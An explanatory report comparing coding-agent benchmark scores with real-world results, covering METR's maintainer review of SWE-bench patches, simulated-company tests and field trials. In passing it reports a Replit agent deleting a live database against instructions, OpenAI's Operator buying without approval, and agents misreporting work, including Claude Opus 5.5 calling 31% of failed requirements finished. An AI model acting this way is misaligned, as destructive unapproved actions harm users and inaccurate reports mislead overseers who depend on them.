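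The weighting is harder to defend, because it ranks GPT-5.5 just above Gemini 2.5 Pro for overall reliability on GAIA (0.79 to 0.78) even though GPT-5.5 has much lower outcome consistency (0.60 to 0.73). A company that needs the same answer every time should prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro on that measure, although it is older and less accurate. The Brier score also needs a baseline. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80, but it would have done better, at 0.84, by stating 79% confidence for every answer. Rabanser and colleagues call their choices subjective and advise users to look at the individual measures.

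### Evidence from real deployments

The paper relates its measures to three incidents involving deployed agents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues match each incident to measures that might have given a warning, such as severity for the deleted database and calibration for the chatbot's advice. They conclude that testing could have revealed all three weaknesses before release.

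This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The team did not run its measures on the three systems or check whether agents with equally poor scores had caused no incidents. To test whether the measures predict failures, the team would need to score a group of agents before release and then compare their failure rates in use.

The scores alone also can't be used to predict a failure rate. In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they cannot yet calculate this probability for agents, because nobody has defined the mix of tasks, the operating conditions or what counts as a failure. A company can define these for its own work and run its own tasks several times before release.

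## Project maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench

A project's maintainers can reject a patch that passes every test, for instance because the code is hard to read or breaks the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches by five models. The maintainers would have merged far fewer of them than the grader passed.

### How the review worked

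The patches came from earlier SWE-bench Verified runs by Epoch AI. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). These three projects provide 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The models' pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to their rates on all 500, so the sample was about as hard for them as the full benchmark.

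The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The grader had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31, which METR included to check whether the grader had rejected valid patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written gold patches. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub and did not say who had written it. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, and they may have recognised a few or guessed from the style that a model had written others.

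The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR asked them to work as they normally would, with two exceptions. They worked without the project's automatic checks, which METR could not run on such old versions of the code, and they overlooked missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write proper ones. Overlooking missing tests favours the agents, since a maintainer would normally ask for them.

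The maintainers saw several solutions to the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR spread the solutions over separate rounds and found no sign of either effect.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

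adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Patches that failed the grader count as rejected. The grader's scores need no adjustment because every gold patch passes the grader's tests.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7 points), and the unadjusted rate averaged 34.9 points below it. Together, these figures imply that the models passed the grader on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the grader, compared with 68% of the human patches.

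The adjustment is correct if maintainers wrongly reject good patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they recognised some gold patches and accepted them for that reason, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted rates are too low. Accepting some bad AI patches would make the adjusted rates too high.

The baseline is also imprecise. It is based on 32 acceptances out of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty, so the size of the gap is less certain than the standard error implies.

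Some of the rejected patches needed only small changes. The maintainers rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted any AI patch more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a success, the unadjusted gap fell by about a third, from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference between them comes from the project or the reviewer. A company's own engineers might be as demanding as the pytest reviewer or more lenient than any of the four reviewers.

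### Reasons for rejection

METR grouped the rejections by their main reason. From least to most serious, the reasons were poor code quality (such as bad style or ignoring the project's standards), breaking other code, and failing to fix the reported problem. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that a substantial share of the patches did not fix the problem. The tests for these patches were too weak, a fault that Yu and colleagues had already found in some Verified tasks. Stricter tests could catch such patches, but they could not catch poor style.

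Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches left the problem unsolved. Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality in many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, so the maintainers accepted hardly any more patches than before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

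In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul objects that good style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The baseline partly accounts for this, because the same maintainers applied their tastes to the human patches and still accepted many more of them. However, it does not correct for a dislike of habits found mainly in AI-written code. If a company's own reviewers shared that dislike, the company would still have to deal with it.

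### Two rankings of the same five models

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Time horizon, grader | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
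| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both standards, but GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. Of the ten pairs of models, six keep their order, three reverse it and one becomes a tie.

The maintainers' horizons are rough estimates because the easiest of Verified's difficulty bands covers everything under 15 minutes, so METR had to extrapolate to distinguish two minutes from eight. METR relies only on the finding that the horizons are much shorter when maintainers decide. The fall in GPT-5's rank is more believable than the other changes because it matches the maintainers' complaints about its code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number of tasks, so a buyer comparing only their scores would have missed this difference.

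### Is acceptance rising more slowly than the score?

Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so a difference this large could fairly easily be due to chance.

The result also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR counted only models that had led SWE-bench Verified at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. With so much uncertainty, the gap could be growing, shrinking or staying the same. The result also varied by project, since acceptance rose more slowly than the score in Sphinx and pytest but apparently faster in scikit-learn. The estimate of the gap itself was much more robust, at 20.6 points for the leading models.

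*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, went further and concluded from the same data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out each model in turn, fitted a flat line and a rising line to the other four acceptance rates, and used each line to predict the missing rate. The average squared error was 0.0100 for the flat line and 0.0129 for the rising line, which correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With only five noisy results, a flat line can easily predict better even if acceptance is rising, because the slope is hard to estimate from four points.

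Readers of a forum copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the sample mixes Anthropic's largest models with mid-sized ones and ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Model size matters little here, because the mid-sized Claude models in the study led SWE-bench Verified when they came out. The lack of newer models is a stronger objection, and Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured their acceptance rates as carefully as those of the older models.

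According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, argues that even a tenfold gap does not last long because capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, the maintainers' horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would grow from 8 to 50 minutes in about 8 to 16 months. But this assumes that the maintainers' horizon grows as fast as the grader's, which the study could not establish.

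### Valid patches that the grader rejected

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%). OpenAI, by contrast, found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks it audited.

Differences in sampling help reconcile the two results. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, which made faulty tests more likely. METR took its failed patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

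The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests or description would make a correct solution fail, while METR's maintainers decided whether to merge a particular agent-written patch. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong. The maintainers would also turn down a patch that works but has poor style, so one in 27 probably understates how often the grader rejects working code.

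METR also relies on the 2024 screening of Verified, but OpenAI's audit found that many unfair tests had survived it.

If the tests wrongly rejected some patches, METR's gap is too large. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, leading agents' scores rose by 6.6 to 12 points. If METR's agents lost as many points to strict tests, and maintainers would accept these patches at the same rate as the others (about 58% after the adjustment), the gap would shrink by 4 to 7 points. That would leave a gap of 17 to 20 points, so most of it would remain even if OpenAI is right about the tests.

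### One attempt without feedback

The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after getting comments from a maintainer. The gold patches are the versions the projects merged. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects better prompts could fix many of the style problems, and it tested only one scaffold.

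METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study of 18 issues from two large projects. The gold patches changed over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests and most had problems with documentation or formatting, though a rejected patch can still save work.

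The staff estimated that the patches that passed would take 26 minutes to repair on average. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for these issues, so starting from the agent's patch could save up to two thirds of the time, not counting the time to review it. The estimate is rough because it covers few patches and comes from the staff rather than the project's own developers.

METR's 24-point gap therefore applies to patches that a company would merge without changes. It does not measure how much an agent helps a programmer who corrects its work.

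### Newer models under maintainers' criteria

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The closest thing to a repeat of that study with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks by maintainers of 36 projects. The maintainers write the criteria in advance, and tests or a language model then apply them, so the maintainers do not review each patch.

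Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be mergeable. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. In the revised version, an agent also scores zero if it takes the solution from the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so the patch would pass a test of the output. It fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function, such as sending warnings to a file, would affect only the first line of these warnings.

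Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. FrontierCode uses different tasks, which Cognition intended to be hard, so the drop doesn't measure METR's gap for a newer model. The FrontierCode scores also understate the share of mergeable patches, because a patch can meet every requirement for merging and still lose points for style.

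In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

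The top two models stayed in the same order on the stricter version, but their lead over the rest grew greatly, and SWE-2 fell behind two models it had beaten. GPT-6 Astra was less than three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on both versions, so METR's finding about GPT-5's code quality may no longer apply to OpenAI's models. The tasks are private, which makes them harder to copy but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria.

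A company can repeat METR's design with its own engineers by mixing an agent's patches with human ones and hiding who wrote them. If the engineers accepted about 40 of 100 AI patches, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size could reveal a gap as large as the one METR found, but it could not separate two similar agents.

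## Tests closer to everyday work: short requests, private code and simulated companies

METR kept SWE-bench's tasks and changed only who judged the results. Every task was still a detailed issue about one public project, and most of the fixes were small. At work, people often make requests in a sentence or two, the code may be private, and the agent may need information that only a colleague knows. Several studies from the second half of 2026 test agents under such conditions. The cause of a lower score is easier to identify when a study changes one condition at a time than when it changes several together.

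### The same fault with less information

In *RealSWE* (August 2026), Kim, Gwon and colleagues changed only the request. To learn how people word requests, they used SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. From 5,851 sessions, they took the first requests that asked for new code or a repair and kept the 718 that a person had typed. They then used GPT-5.4 to sort the content of these requests, and of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro, by type of information.

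A bug report can contain the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, details of the software environment, and additional information such as links or dates. A feature request can contain the feature, its motivation and additional information. Requests with only the problem or feature, or with nothing more than additional information, made up 88% of the typed requests and 7% of the benchmark tasks. The desired behaviour appeared in 5% of typed bug reports and 74% of those in the benchmarks.

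The typed requests were not much shorter than benchmark tasks. They averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four coding benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. A user can make a request long by pasting in an error message without explaining what should happen instead.

To measure the effect of the missing information, Kim and colleagues built 381 task families, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for feature requests. GPT-5.4 labelled each sentence of the original text with one kind of information, then rewrote the text as a casual instruction, leaving error messages, code and file paths unchanged. The researchers could then include or omit each kind of information without changing the project's code or the gold patch.

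One family comes from the Sphinx task sphinx-7440:

| Information | Original issue | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A warning that "mysql" is a duplicate glossary term | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning |
| Desired behaviour | Sphinx should treat MySQL and mysql as different terms | Left out |
| Steps to reproduce | Commands that build the documentation and trigger the warning | Left out |
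| Environment | Software versions | Left out |
| Additional information | Background to the report | Left out |

An agent can easily guess the desired behaviour here, but other short requests allow several reasonable fixes.

The team ran seven models in the same simple scaffold, three times on the original texts and three times on short requests that matched the mix in SWE-chat:

| Model | Original text | Short request | Change in points |
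|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. An agent that lost the same proportion would fall from 75% to about 65%. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

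### Which missing information mattered

Kim and colleagues traced the loss by removing one kind of information at a time, using four of the models. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, the environment and the steps to reproduce together lowered the pass rate by only 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 59.4% of the bugs with the original text, 56.6% with only the problem and the desired behaviour, and 48.1% with only the problem.

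For feature requests, including the motivation raised scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that gain came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A feature request already describes what the software should do, so the motivation adds less. The casual style alone made no clear difference. A person reporting a bug to a coding agent can therefore recover most of the loss by adding a sentence about what should happen instead.

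The ranking changed little, with 19 of the 21 pairs of models keeping their order. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the team counted a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded, MiMo gained a statistically significant 3.7 points on Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3). In the average pass rates, it gained only 1.5 points on Qwen and finished 0.5 points ahead, a lead smaller than the variation between runs. MiMo was clearly cheaper, at 6.5 cents per task compared with 16.1 for Qwen.

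### Weaknesses that RealSWE shares with SWE-bench

RealSWE is also a benchmark, and it uses SWE-bench's tasks and graders. The hidden tests were written for the full issue and are just as strict when the request is shorter. Some of the 8-point loss from leaving out the desired behaviour may therefore come from fixes that the user would have accepted but the tests rejected. The tasks are also public, so a model that has memorised the original issue can fill in what the short request leaves out, which would make the measured loss too small.

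The 88% figure describes only requests that people typed themselves. Of the 1,589 first requests for coding work, the team removed 871, mostly because an agent or another tool had written them. These included 523 plans from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such plans probably contain more detail than typed requests, so agents may lack information less often than the 88% suggests. Agents can also get some of the information they need from project files with standing instructions, which the length comparison leaves out.

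The agents also had only one message to work from, whereas a real user can reply when the result is wrong. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds recorded multi-turn sessions using a simulated user who steps in under conditions taken from the original session. It measures both the final code and how much correction the agent needed. A test like this could show how much of the loss a second message recovers.

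Kim and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Those models may be better at working out what the user wants, so the 6.4 points may not apply to them.

### Two thirds of the tests, 8% of the assignments

Each of the 101 assignments in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and concerns a different real software project. Cornelißen (2026) describes the set-up in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has access to a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes. The requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, write and test the code, and hand over the work with a note.

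Private automatic tests grade the result. An assignment counts as complete only if it passes all its tests.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The first column gives credit for parts of an assignment and the second does not. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and the agent meets each one with probability 0.63, independently of the others. It then completes the whole assignment with probability

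0.63⁶ = 0.06

or 6%. The real assignments are large. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average, so there are many places for one mistake to fail the whole assignment.

Similarly, in a test by the payments company Stripe, agents averaged 78.1% on building payment systems, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

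SWE-bench gives no partial credit either, so the 8% is the figure to compare with its pass rate. But SWE-bench tasks are far smaller, so the fall from over 90% on SWE-bench Verified to 8% combines the effects of larger tasks, scattered requirements and different projects.

In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start instead of leaving them scattered. Each model's share of passed tests rose by about 16 points, to almost 79% for Astra, but neither completed any more assignments. In the simple calculation with six independent requirements, Astra's completion rate would have risen from 6% to 24%. The extra passes must have gone mostly to assignments that still failed at least one other test. Finding the requirements is therefore difficult for the models, but it is not the only difficulty that keeps them from completing assignments.

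### Where Claude Opus 5.5 lost requirements

The researchers also traced individual requirements through Claude Opus 5.5's runs. When the model first asked about an item on the project board, it went to the colleague responsible 93% of the time, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was poor follow-up. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never asked again.

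Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the model had the information it needed to meet that requirement. In 49 runs, the model stopped before finishing the work.

Its handover notes were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests. A manager who relied on the notes would not know which parts needed more work. SWE-bench does not measure whether an agent reports its own progress accurately.

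SWE-CoWork also has weaknesses. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues, and the researchers did not test whether people would answer in the same way. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour. The tests for a 3,000-line change may also require details that nobody told the agent, as OpenAI found in much smaller tasks. If even one test in each assignment were unfair, the completion rate would be close to zero however good the agent was. The eight completed assignments show that not every assignment has such a test. The 63% figure is less sensitive to these faults, because one unfair test lowers it only slightly.

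An agent that completes 8 of 101 assignments could have a true completion rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so Astra's lead of one assignment over Opus 5.5 is no reason to prefer Astra.

### A simulated company where the best agent passes 70%

Agents can avoid low scores in a simulated company even when partial work earns no credit. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has to handle routine duties and a project across departments while new events arrive. It solves a workday only if it completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action.

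Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. With so few days, the margin of error for each of the two leaders is about 12 or 13 points. Claude's lead over Gemini is therefore uncertain, but both clearly outperformed most of the other models. ORGWorld covers office work and SWE-CoWork covers large software changes, so the difference between 70% on ORGWorld and 8% on SWE-CoWork reflects the tasks more than the models.

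The way designers choose tasks can also lower scores. *CoworkerBench* (2026) has 100 tasks, each covering one day in a small simulated organisation. AI agents generated the candidate tasks, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed, so the pass rate cannot be used to estimate the share of ordinary workdays an agent would handle. The selection may also favour models outside that group, because the tasks target the weaknesses of the four.

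Two other features may raise the scores. The simulated colleagues may be more patient or cooperative than people, and in the runs that people reviewed, the grading model's mistakes were too lenient. Which model should play the colleagues has been an open question since *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an earlier simulated software company that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this role because it gave the best results in preliminary trials. None of these simulations has yet shown that its ranking of agents matches their performance among real colleagues.

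### Ten tasks on private code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a different test from the similarly named RealSWE. The company licensed private code from other businesses, so the solutions were not on the public internet. It ran eight combinations of model and scaffold eight times on each of ten tasks, 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex with 33.8%.

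One task is to repair a billing service that issues invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service to calculate it and some collect no tax. Exempt customers must not be charged tax, and a rejected address must not stop an invoice. Unlike most requests in SWE-chat, the instruction describes the desired behaviour at length, but it leaves the agent to find the relevant code. Missing information about the goal therefore does not explain the low scores.

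Ten tasks are too few to rank these agents. The leader's margin of error is between about 11 points, if repeated runs of a task are as informative as new tasks, and about 30 points, if each task always has the same outcome. Its lead is only 5 points. Specific Labs is a vendor reporting on its own test, and outsiders cannot check the tasks. The result shows that agents can still fail on company code, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the code being private.

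Company work often involves several connected services, which also lower agents' scores on public code. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests agents on 171 real changes that work only if the agent edits more than one project. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 58.5%. The most common type of failure, at 44.2%, was an inconsistency between the projects. For example, an agent might change the format of a message in one service and leave another relying on the old format.

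### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested agents on work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The score is the share of requirements on a checklist that the output meets, judged by the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the AI.

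In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure, because every output would have needed revision and the models may have met the easier requirements but missed the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models, a mistake that could make a report's conclusion useless even if much of the rest were correct.

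The November round again tested six models, including two newer ones, and staff graded the work by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index.

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is much broader than SWE-bench or GAIA. It combines results from many benchmarks, including mathematics, so its leaders' failure on Epoch AI's tasks is not direct evidence about either of the two tests. Similar totals on a broad index can also hide opposite strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores for the two leaders of the October round:

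| Model | Whole index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra was ahead overall and Fable on software. An employer who needs programmers would learn more from the last column than from the total.

Epoch AI's test uses real work, but it has only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average gap would be about 17 points, too wide to separate models of similar ability. The results also reflect one organisation's taste. In October, staff preferred a simple chart by an Epoch designer to a crowded one by Fable 5.1.

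The tasks change as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of the original work AI can do, and scores from rounds with different tasks are harder to compare.

A model's rank also depends on the kind of work in the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a company that wanted a model for programming could choose badly if it looked only at the overall result.

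## Coding agents measured in actual use

Epoch AI took its tasks from its daily work, but its staff still ran them as a test. Other studies measure agents on work that people would have done anyway. They record things that a benchmark's pass rate doesn't measure directly: how long the work takes, how often an agent finishes it without help, or how often a software project accepts the result.

### METR's randomised trial in early 2025

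*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The tools are long out of date, but the results show how wrong people can be about the time AI saves them.

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add before a simulated coin toss decided, for each task, whether they could use AI, so they could not save the easier tasks for AI. One task was to fix a function that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences. When the developers could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

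Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain.

Coding agents already did fairly well on benchmarks at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 34% and 63% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Such scores are compatible with a slowdown, because a benchmark does not count the time a person spends writing prompts and checking the output. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and each attempt with AI costs the developer one hour. If half the attempts succeed and the developer does the other tasks by hand, the average time is

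1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 hours

and AI saves nothing. A developer who could do the task by hand in less than two hours would lose time.

The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all reported having to modify AI-written code. They also knew undocumented things about their projects, such as which line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, and therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

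### Why the follow-up trial could not settle the question

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

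METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

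Holding back a few tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand. AI shortens eight of them by 4% and the other two by 90%, as in the example of 20 hours and two. Over all ten tasks, AI saves

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 90% = 21%

of the time. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds a saving of 4%.

The time records were also less reliable than before. Some developers did other work while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. Some did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

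The best score on Verified rose by six points in the six months to February 2026. For the returning developers, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a time saving in the second. Scores and field results therefore both improved between 2025 and 2026, but it isn't possible to tell from the trials how much time a further ten points would save.

### OpenAI's agents on its own research

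By 2026, researchers at AI companies were giving agents whole tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed such tasks with nobody stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
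| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September, in a report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, leaving out any whose outcome it could not clearly establish. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need for the task. The results therefore depend on the accuracy of both the classifier and the time estimates, and the excluded tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

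EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the method for November was updated. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure the agents' improvement alone.

The differences between kinds of work show how much such a change could matter. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose a team gives an agent only these two kinds of task. If 20% of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is

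0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%

and if 60% are monitoring, it is 57%. The team would see a rise of more than 20 points although the agent had not improved at all. Equally, a new project with more serving code could make a good agent look as if it had got worse.

No single score can predict both 79% and 25%. To forecast how well an agent will do its work, a company needs the agent's success rate on each kind of task and an estimate of how often each kind occurs. SWE-bench Verified mainly measures success on small Python bug fixes.

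The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 95.5% by June, far above OpenAI's rates, but few of its tasks would take an engineer more than an hour. With the best score so close to 100%, the benchmark also leaves little room to show further progress on longer work.

METR has tested agents on much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models, meaning the task length at which they succeed about half the time, at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on research tasks only about a tenth as long.

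Part of this difference comes from how the two organisations count successes. A model in a METR test has to finish alone, but a researcher at OpenAI can step in as soon as something looks wrong. The task then no longer counts as an unaided success. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save the researcher most of that time, so the unaided rate can understate its usefulness.

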